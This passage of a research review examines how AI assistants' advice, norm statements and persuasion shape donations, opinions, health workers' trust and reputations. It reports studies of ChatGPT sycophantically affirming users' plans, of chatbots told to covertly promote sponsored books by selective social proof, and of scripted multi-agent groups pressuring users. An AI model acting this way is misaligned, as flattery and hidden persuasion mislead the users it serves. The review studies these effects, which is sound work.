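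Maier and colleagues explain the result by what the advisers recommended. ChatGPT named an amount in 64% of its chats and the human advisers in 33% of theirs, but the average amounts were almost identical (£36.7 and £35.9). When the researchers gave the model the decision outside any chat with a participant, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. They conclude that it moved towards its users' views during the chats. The instructions may also have influenced the advice, because both kinds of adviser had read the same example, in which a woman donates £47.

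This account is a better explanation of why the two kinds of adviser had similar effects than of why neither changed donations. The average suggestion was about £6 above what people gave without advice. If everyone who heard an amount from ChatGPT had moved a fifth of the way towards it, the average donation would have risen by less than £1. The experiment was likely to detect only differences of about £8 or more. It therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an assistant kept recommending £97.

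The chats are also a fairer test of sycophancy than Cheng and colleagues' comparison with Reddit, because ChatGPT and the human advisers had the same task. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both rarely challenged it outright (0% and 3%, respectively).

### When human advice did more

In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026), advice from both humans and AI made people more cooperative or generous in games played for real money, but human advice had a larger effect. The games were a Dictator Game, a public goods game in which players contribute to a shared fund, and a stag hunt, in which cooperation pays best but only if both players choose it. Human advice raised cooperation in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the fund by 19% and gifts in the Dictator Game by 8%.

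The humans and the chatbots gave very different advice. Babin and Chauhan describe the human advice as more specific and more concerned with norms, while the chatbots wrote more about risk and strategy. The chatbots' advice for the Dictator Game, reproduced in the appendix to the 2024 preprint, lists reasons to give everything, keep everything or find a middle ground, and adds that "There is no right or wrong answer". It mentions that many cultures value fairness, which is close to an injunctive norm statement, but also points out that the player can simply keep the money.

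A reader of that list learns that any choice is defensible. The difference may therefore come from what the advice recommended rather than who wrote it. Maier and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the human advisers and ChatGPT suggested similar amounts and donations hardly differed. Self-selection also complicates Babin and Chauhan's experiment. Some players received a source at random, but others chose one or paid for it, and those who chose a person may have been more cooperative to begin with.

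A chatbot with a fixed aim can have more influence. *AI Advice and Cooperation*, a conference presentation, describes a chatbot that researchers built either to promote or to oppose cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Players' choices and beliefs moved in the direction the chatbot favoured, even when the players knew it was biased. However, the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they were deciding whether to cooperate with another player, not whether to give to charity.

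### Five agents who all donate

Unlike a single adviser, a group can show people what others do as well as tell them what to do. Researchers in Singapore have tested whether AI agents can act as such a group. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 29 people talked with five agents about donating to Save the Children. Each participant chose a donation from $0 to $5 before the chat and again afterwards, knowing that the researchers would deduct it from their $5 payment. The agents' profiles matched the participant's own ethnicity, gender, age and occupation in some cases and differed in the rest.

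| | Similar agents (13 people) | Different agents (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation before | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Gave more than before | 8 people | 4 people |
| Perceived descriptive norm | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Perceived injunctive norm | 6.50 | 5.35 |

Participants also reported more peer pressure from the similar agents. One wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." The norm questions were about the group in the chat, so high ratings may show only that participants had noticed what the agents favoured, not that they had changed their view of what real people do.

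The rise from $0.23 to $1.04 was statistically significant, but it rests on 13 people whose final donations varied widely. Of those 13, 8 gave more, compared with 4 of 16 in the other group. This difference was just significant in the test that Feng and colleagues used (*p* = 0.047), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07. The study also excluded four people from one group and one from the other for failing attention checks.

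The pilot had no group without a chat and no group with a single agent. Being asked a second time, after a discussion of children in need, might be enough to make people give more. The agents followed scripts adapted from earlier research on persuading people to donate, with GPT-4 tailoring some of the replies, whereas ChatGPT had no such script in the £97 experiment. The pilot's larger effect could therefore come from persuasion, from the agents' resemblance to the participant or from the number of agents. The comparison between similar and different agents tests only the effect of resemblance.

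### One agent, three or five

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, had about 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Three agents also had more influence than one on opinions about video games, but not about self-driving cars. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt coercive and provoked resistance, but they did not measure resistance directly, and the results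 don't establish that five had less influence than three.

People with five agents reported more pressure to agree than people with one. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants did not report that larger groups influenced them more as a source of information, which is reasonable because the agents may all run on the same model. Age may partly explain the difference in pressure, because the people with five agents were about seven years younger on average, and younger people in that group reported more pressure. The experiment measured opinions and had around 30 people per group, so it can't confirm the pilot's result about donations.

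Song and colleagues call the agents' shared view a "computer-created" social norm, to distinguish it from a message that reports what people do. When five agents all speak in favour of donating, the apparent reference group exists only in the chat, and the agents make no claim about real people that could be right or wrong, as a council does when it writes that "96% pay promptly". Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage because a campaign could use such a group even where few real people behave well. They also warn that someone could use one to press people into decisions against their interests.

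### Knowing that the others are machines

Telling people that they are dealing with bots may offer limited protection against the bots' influence. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students in Heidelberg answered questions alone and then again after seeing the unanimous answers of three simple bots. The instructions identified them as bots, but they had human faces and nicknames. On factual questions, students made 63.4% of the possible net switches to the bots' answer. On economic policy, they moved 22.9% of the way to the bots' position. Students whose bots held a more extreme version of their own view moved about as much as the others. Regression to the mean would have moved them the opposite way, so it probably doesn't explain the shift. Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025).

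People may respond differently when the group's behaviour costs them money. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put one bot into each group of four in a public goods game with 236 human players. Calling the bot an AI instead of a human made no detectable difference to contributions or perceived norms. People gave more after rounds in which their group had given more, which looks like a response to a descriptive norm. But the researchers randomised only the bot's label and strategy, and contributions and perceived norms differed little whether the bot gave everything, matched the group's average or gave nothing. A single bot among three people, who saw its contributions only as part of the group's total, seems to have had little influence on the norm.

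### How to separate advice from numbers

A unanimous group of agents could affect donations differently from a lone assistant for several reasons. A user who disagrees with five agents is outnumbered, rather than in a one-to-one disagreement. The agents can also present donating as something that everyone does. And scripted agents keep to their position, whereas an ordinary assistant tends to accommodate its user. This last difference doesn't depend on the number of agents, and the existing donation experiments can't separate it from the other two.

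An experiment could give everyone the same £97 donation decision, ask each person for a provisional amount, and then randomly assign them to one of five groups.

| Group | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No chat | Whether people change their minds when asked twice |
| One agent, scripted to argue for a fixed amount | Persuasion without a group |
| Five agents sharing the same script | The effect of numbers |
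| Five agents, one of whom disagrees | The effect of unanimity |
| One agent that truthfully reports what earlier participants gave | A descriptive norm statement by an assistant |

If the number of agents matters, five agents should raise donations more than one agent with the same script. If the pressure depends on unanimity, a single dissenter among the five should remove much of that difference. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found some support for the second prediction in an experiment where 348 people made predictions, for example about strangers' incomes, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants relied too heavily on panels that largely agreed, and one dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. However, the AIs' agreement varied from case to case and was not randomly assigned, and participants were asked to make accurate predictions, not to donate.

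Participants should also estimate what real people give. If five agents raised donations without changing those estimates, the cause would more likely be pressure within the chat than a new belief about what other people give. The experiment would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about £5.

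## Health advice and political persuasion: norm appeals made by chatbots

Most of the AI experiments so far tested advice, verdicts or persuasion. A study of health workers in India came closer to testing norm statements, because it varied which people or institutions the same chatbot advice cited. The other evidence in this section comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade people, and from an audit of what models write when nobody has asked them to persuade.

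### One answer in four wordings

India has nearly a million community health workers called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists). They are typically women with a high-school education who help local families with matters such as pregnancy and vaccination. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots. The table shows how each bot answered a question about when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Each worker saw the bots in two pairs and chose the one she preferred from each pair, so each bot was compared 61 times.

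| Wording | Example | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The BCG vaccine should be given at birth" | 22 (36.1%) |
| Descriptive | "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth" | 36 (59.0%) |
| Peer story | "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth" | 53 (86.9%) |
| Official | "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth" | 11 (18.0%) |

Only the descriptive wording is clearly a norm statement. The peer story cites a single colleague. Wadhwa and colleagues class the official wording as an injunctive norm, but it states an institution's rule rather than what other health workers approve of. The bots also had different names, pictures and tones, so the study compares whole personas more than individual sentences.

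The workers liked the peer stories for reasons rooted in their daily work. Many said they usually ask another ASHA before a supervisor, who may be several kilometres away. One recalled a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. After that, she stopped asking about her mistakes. The official bot reminded workers of a government circular, and one felt it was checking her instead of helping.

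The order of the other three bots is less certain. All 20 workers who compared the descriptive and neutral bots preferred the descriptive one, and all 19 who compared the neutral and official bots preferred the neutral one. But workers preferred the descriptive bot to the official one by only 13 to 9, which could easily be chance.

### Accepting advice that was wrong

Each worker then read four exchanges and said whether she would follow the bot's advice. About half of the advice was wrong. Two exchanges covered routine questions with a clear answer, and the other two covered situations where official guidance exists but is hard to apply, such as a mother who wants to give birth in a health facility against her family's wishes. In that case, the correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the incorrect advice was to stop. The table shows how often workers said they would follow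 the advice, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Wording | Clear case, correct | Clear case, incorrect | Ambiguous case, correct | Ambiguous case, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% (9 of 11) | 55.6% (10 of 18) | 85.7% (12 of 14) | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
| Descriptive | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (8 of 14) | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 80.0% (12 of 15) |
| Peer story | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 90.0% (18 of 20) | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 100% (16 of 16) |
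| Official | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 88.9% (16 of 18) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

The wording had little effect on whether workers accepted correct advice. With the two kinds of case combined, they accepted it 79 to 90% of the time from every bot. Wording mattered much more when the advice was wrong. Workers accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers from the peer-story bot and 2 of 25 from the official one. The groups were small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

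Workers accepted 20 of 29 wrong answers when the bot cited a percentage of their colleagues (a descriptive norm) and 18 of 33 when it cited nobody. This difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that a descriptive norm makes people more likely to accept bad advice. With the descriptive norm, workers accepted 57% of wrong answers in clear cases and 80% in ambiguous ones. This fits the idea that people rely more on others when they are unsure, but it is based on the same 29 answers.

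### Why the disliked bot did better

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the results to how carefully the workers read. In the interviews, one worker said she gave "just a quick yes" to a friendly confirmation of something she did every day. Another had never heard the bot's incorrect claim that a missed measles vaccine should not be given later, but accepted it because a colleague had supposedly said the same. She thought it might be an update she had missed. The official tone, by contrast, made workers slow down and compare the advice with their training.

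Another possible reason is that a trained worker may know the Health Department's guidelines and recognise a misquotation, but she has no way of knowing what Radhika said. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral bot's wrong answers contradicted the same training and workers accepted more than half of them. But when the bot named the department, workers may have known what to check the answer against. If so, official wording would protect trained workers much better than members of the public, who could believe an assistant that misquoted a guideline.

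In the ambiguous cases, "correct" meant what the official training material recommended. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that experienced colleagues are often a better guide than a protocol to what a family will accept, so trusting them is usually sensible. The danger is that a chatbot can sound like a colleague without having her knowledge or being accountable for the result. One new worker said she would rather see the department's guidelines because she didn't yet know the other ASHAs in her area. Even so, when she was unsure of an answer, she accepted it because another ASHA supposedly did the same.

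The study measured how much the workers said they trusted the advice. Nobody acted on the answers, and the researchers did not measure any patient's health. They wrote the replies themselves and showed them as still images to keep the content identical across the bots. They suggest that norms may be more powerful in conversation than on posters or in text messages, where a meta-analysis of 89 trials found little average effect on health behaviour. The study could not test this because the workers could not reply to the mock-ups.

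### Telling a model to use norms in political arguments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments on live conversations, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. One of the eight randomly assigned instructions told the model to appeal to norms by demonstrating that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position. This is closer to an injunctive norm than to a descriptive one.

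The plain instruction, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much larger or smaller the effects of the other instructions were, averaged across the experiments.

| Instruction | Difference from the plain instruction (points) |
|---|---|
| Information: present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 |
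| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate: argue as British parliamentarians do | +1.26 |
| Norms: show that others agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling: share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the listener's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views first | −1.53 |

The estimate for norms is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +0.5 points, calculated from the standard error that Hackenburg and colleagues published. In the final experiment, which used only commercial models, the norms instruction did 0.91 points worse than the plain one (*p* = 0.049). This is weak evidence of harm because the result is only just significant and was one of four comparisons.

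The norm-based conversations still moved opinions by about 8.4 points, roughly as much as conversations under the plain instruction, which also allowed models to mention other people's views. The experiment shows that asking models for norm appeals made them no more persuasive than they would have been anyway.

One likely reason is that the appeals replaced facts. In the first set of conversations, models made an average of 4.1 checkable claims under the norms instruction and 8.9 under the information instruction. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the difference in claims could explain the whole 0.87-point gap between the two instructions in the first set. However, claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

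The subject may also matter. On a contested political question, most people know that many others disagree, and support from the wrong group can put them off, as Rand and Yoeli found with masks. The health workers in Rajasthan were making a practical decision and heard about someone who did the same job nearby. That difference could explain why a colleague's story was so influential there, while an instruction to tell stories did not increase political persuasion.

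### Opinions and signatures

The political experiments measured opinions, but norms can change what people do without changing their private attitudes, so these experiments may have missed the effects of norms. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, people who discussed a petition with a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had a neutral chat.

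The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in that experiment, the two effects had a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised them by 23.7 points.

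None of the eight strategies appealed to norms, so the earlier null result can't show whether telling people that others have signed would lead them to sign too. All eight strategies had broadly similar effects on signatures, so an instruction to appeal to norms might well have had a similar effect, though this is a guess.

### What models write without instructions

Models might also make norm appeals when nobody has told them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for such appeals in simulated conversations based on 40 Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or upset, and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, replied. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each reply.

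All but three of the 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade contained at least one persuasion technique. The definition is broad enough that an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a "logical appeal", though many users would simply call it an answer. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The Reddit users relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and also used injunctive norms, which were rare or absent in the models' replies.

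Descriptive norms did appear, under the label "social proof". Poungpeth and colleagues give the example of a student with depression who learns that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. Social proof was not among the six most common techniques. One of those six, encouragement, appeared in 19.6% of replies, so social proof can't have appeared in more than that.

That probably understates how often assistants tell users what is normal. One of the examples given to the labelling model was a reply to a smoker who had failed to quit. The sample answer marked "Millions of people have been where you are" as social proof but left unmarked "it's completely normal to feel discouraged", which is also a norm statement. In a test, only about 58% of the labels matched those of human experts. None of the four forums was devoted to the questions where a norm statement might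 matter most, such as whether to declare some income or who was to blame for a quarrel.

The models argued harder when explicitly told to persuade, but not mainly by appealing to norms. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, while prompts for the user to reflect fell from about a fifth to 3.7%.

### Social proof in a bookshop

A commercial aim can make appeals to other people much more common. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

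| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

When Salvi and colleagues told the models to persuade, the models used social proof 33 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The researchers had not told them to use that tactic on particular books. Without the instruction to persuade, the models' descriptions of sponsored and other books were almost identical on seven measures of language, such as length and confidence, but the researchers did not count social proof separately in those chats.

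A claim that a novel is popular appeals to a descriptive norm and carries little moral weight, but selective use of such claims matters for other subjects. An assistant can mislead with true statements if it mentions what other people do only when that favours the choice it is promoting. Only 22.3% of participants whose chatbot had been told to persuade, without labels or concealment, reported any bias.

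Social proof had no significant link with participants' choices once the analysis included the chatbot's other tactics. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives, described them flatly or tailored its praise to the participant. Because the models varied their tactics in response to each participant, these correlations can't show whether a claim about popularity would have sold books by itself.

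## Effects on a whole population

A few AI assistants answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, so even a small effect on each user could change many decisions. An error that several assistants share could shift average behaviour in one direction. Nobody has measured such effects across a population. The evidence consists of usage figures, experiments on individuals and simulations.

### How many people ask, and how many follow

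*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites estimates that GPT-4o had 800 million users and that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. These figures imply as many as 160 million advice seekers in 2025, and use has grown since. The number who ask moral questions is unknown, because "personal advice" also covers diets and job applications.

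The same team ran a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Following the advice did not make people lastingly happier than chatting about hobbies did.

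These are self-reports about general advice rather than about norm statements. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so people seem to readily say this, and some would have done the same thing anyway. When Maier and colleagues recorded donations instead of asking people what they had done, advice made no detectable difference.

### An illustration of scale

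A rough estimate needs three numbers:

acts changed = users × share asking × change in probability per conversation

The table assumes that a billion people use assistants and that either 2% or 20% of them ask one question in a year to which a norm statement is relevant. It uses three values for the change in probability. The first is zero, as in the donation experiment. The other two come from human-written messages: a 1.4-percentage-point increase from adding moral appeals to tax reminders, and an 8.5-point increase in sign-ups for the job service from the chart in Riyadh.

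| Change in probability | 20 million people ask | 200 million people ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 points | 280,000 acts | 2.8 million acts |
| 8.5 points | 1.7 million acts | 17 million acts |

This example is not a forecast. Of the three numbers, the change in probability matters most and is the least certain. The 16-point gap between Luettgau and colleagues' groups can't be used to estimate it, because the control group was following different advice.

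Existing AI experiments are also too small to show whether such small changes happen. If half of people would do something anyway, an experiment needs about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.4 percentage points. The donation experiment was far smaller, so its null result doesn't rule out millions of changed acts, but it isn't evidence for them either.

The formula also adds together changes in opposite directions. If an assistant persuades a million people to declare some income and another million to hide it, the formula gives two million changed acts, even though the number of honest returns is the same as before.

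### When people hear the average again and again

People may ask similar questions for years, and what they do after one answer helps to determine the average that a later answer reports. The model of household energy use, in which people close a share *b* of their gap to the stated average, can be extended to cover this. If the stated average is accurate every time, the part of the original gap that remains after *n* rounds is:

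(1 − b)ⁿ

Suppose four freelancers declare 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their cash income, and *b* is 0.2. The last two rows show how the average changes when the assistant is wrong.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First freelancer | 40% | 46% | 60.2% | 66.8% |
| Second freelancer | 60% | 62% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Third freelancer | 80% | 78% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
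| Fourth freelancer | 100% | 94% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| Average, if statements are accurate | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average, if each statement is 5 points below the current average | 70% | 69% | 65% | 60% |
| Average, if every statement is "65%" | 70% | 69% | 66.6% | 65.5% |

As with household energy use, accurate statements only make people more alike. This does harm when the behaviour is a legal duty. The fourth freelancer begins by declaring all their income and ends up hiding more than a quarter of it, so no one in the group fully obeys the law any more.

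If the error *e* stays at 5 points, the average falls by *b* × *e*, or 1 point, in every round, because each new statement starts from an average that the previous one lowered. This happens only if the assistant keeps updating its figure and makes the same error each time. An assistant that repeats one wrong figure from old training data does less damage, because the average stops falling when it reaches that figure.

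This model could be wrong in several ways. People may not believe the statement. If they disregard half of what they read, *b* is effectively 0.1 and the average falls half as fast. Landes and colleagues found that participants rejected advice that came with absurd reasons, and *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites this as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly. But users have little reason to object to a wrong percentage that sounds plausible.

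Habit, family and letters from the tax authority also influence people. Suppose these pull each person back towards their original conduct, closing a share *h* of the gap in every round. The average then settles *b* × *e* / *h* away from where it began. If *h* is also 0.2 and the error is still 5 points, the average stops at 65%, and the four freelancers end up at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The differences between them halve instead of disappearing. With a weaker pull (*h* = 0.05), the average would fall by 20 points before settling.

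Competing assistants would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and their errors about everyday norms partly overlap. The value of *b* is also doubtful, because it is based on the San Marcos figure, which regression to the mean could explain.

### Judging who deserves help

An assistant's verdict can also affect the person it is about. Someone who asks whether a neighbour behaved badly by refusing to lend a ladder may treat that neighbour differently afterwards. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) studied what would happen if everyone took such verdicts from a language model.

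In the theory of indirect reciprocity, people help those who have a good reputation, not just those who have helped them. In each round of a donation game, one player can give up some units so that another gains more. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5, a player who helps once and receives help once gains 4 units overall. A player who never helps keeps their units but may lose their good reputation, and with it the help of others.

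The outcome then depends on how onlookers assign reputations. Under all four rules below, helping a good person is good and refusing a good person is bad. The rules differ on how to judge someone who deals with a person of bad reputation. The last column gives the average share of interactions in which simulated players helped, when they all had the same opinion of each player.

| Rule | Helping a bad person is... | Refusing a bad person is... | Cooperation |
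|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good | About 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | About 75% |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | About 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | About 24% |

Under Shunning, anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread. Image Score has a milder form of the same problem, because players who refuse to help a cheat look like cheats themselves. Stern-Judging avoids this by giving them a good reputation for refusing.

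To find out which rules models follow, Pires and colleagues gave 21 of them 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described someone who helped or refused to help another person, and stated that person's reputation. The model had to answer "good" or "bad". With one exception, Llama 2 7B, the models broadly agreed on how to judge people who dealt with someone good. They disagreed about people who dealt with someone bad:

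- Most fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, with newer and larger versions usually closer to Simple Standing.
- Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to Stern-Judging.
- Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Image Score with Shunning.
- Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

Verdicts also varied with the names in the story, which suggested gender and cultural background, and varied more with the kind of help involved.

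The researchers then tested these rules in a simulated population of 100 players, with no human participants. Each player always helped, never helped or helped only people with a good reputation, and tended to copy whoever was doing better. Under most models' rules, players cooperated in 50% to 75% of interactions. GPT-4o's rules led to less cooperation than their similarity to Simple Standing would suggest, because GPT-4o sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone with a good reputation.

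The ranking changed when players formed private opinions of one another and could disagree. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, produced almost none. Under Stern-Judging, two onlookers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about whoever helped the recipient, so one mistake leads to others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to Image Score and ignores the recipient's reputation, produced moderate cooperation in both settings.

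When Pires and colleagues told some models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models unexpectedly moved towards Image Score. This rule is a sensible choice if opinions are private, but far from the best if they are public. A developer who asked a model to promote cooperation could therefore end up with a rule that supports less cooperation.

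The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same language model and fully adopts its verdict, which real users do not. The language models used are also old. The prompts made the model an outside observer with a neutral account of events, whereas real users often describe their own conduct and leave out the other person's side. If assistants told both parties to every quarrel that they had behaved well, reputations would no longer distinguish people who help from people who don't. In this kind of theoretical model, never helping would then be the best strategy. This is an inference from the theory, and Pires and colleagues did not simulate it.

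### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so a model should call slavery wrong. It also says models must never steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by manipulation or selective emphasis.

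The examples in that version show that OpenAI wanted the model to be neutral only on some questions. The model should answer "Absolutely!" when a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, but should tell a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend that only they can decide. Under the rule for contested questions, the model may not give its own verdict but should describe social norms. As a side effect, it will make more statements about norms, so their accuracy matters more.

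OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Objectivity remains the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it expects them to like it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tells models not to turn requests for help into unwanted lectures.

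*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which a model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Guidance about character may work better in cases that no rule covers. But outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, such as presenting several perspectives, than whether it showed good character when it told someone that a lie was understandable.

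### Citizen deliberation as a standard

Rules for developers don't settle what influence on users is acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly selected citizens give their opinions on policies, read balanced material, discuss the policies in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. The idea is that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

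The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. Across the proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls (*p* = 0.02 for questions on American politics and 0.01 for questions on AI chatbots). Opinions showed no such pattern among people who talked about travel.

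Deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a ten-point scale, but the chats left the gap about the same (+0.03). Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after the chats, although the difference from the control group was not significant (*p* = 0.07). These results don't test the prediction, from the model of repeated averages, that people become more alike, because the chats were general discussions in which the AI models had no instruction to report what other people think.

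The six models also had very similar effects on opinion, with no significant differences overall. If the same is true of moral questions, switching between assistants would not protect the public much from a leaning that the models share.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to score well on this comparison, because a chatbot could shift opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, but by quite different means. The benchmark is also useful for only some of what assistants write. Tax records can show whether "most people declare their tips" is true, and a survey can show whether most people disapprove of hiding them. Deliberation is more useful for questions such as whether the tax is fair, which no record or survey can answer.

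### Speaking, holding back and "it depends"

The case for stating norms is that users often already have mistaken beliefs about them, as the husbands in Riyadh did. An assistant that won't discuss what others think leaves those mistakes uncorrected. Users who ask about a norm also have some claim to a direct answer.

The main argument for restraint is scale. An assistant that wrongly says "everyone pads their expenses" can mislead millions of people who never compare what they were told, whereas a friend who says it misleads one. People often accept a moral judgement without needing the reasons for it, and even an accurate figure can encourage an offence by showing that it is common. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI justified its neutrality by writing that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

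An AI that withholds its view still influences users. OpenAI's document describes refusing to discuss a divisive topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies about their own conduct as approval. Answering "it depends" suggests that reasonable people disagree. They do disagree about skipping a cousin's wedding, but not about whether the law requires a waiter to declare tips, and a waiter who hears "it depends" may conclude that the rule is optional.

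The two cases conflict less if an assistant separates the parts of its answer. It can state the law plainly. If it has a reliable figure for what others do or think, it can give that figure and say which group it describes. Otherwise, it can leave out any mention of "most people". If the answer really depends on something, the assistant can say what, for example whether the cousin is expecting the user and how much the journey would cost.
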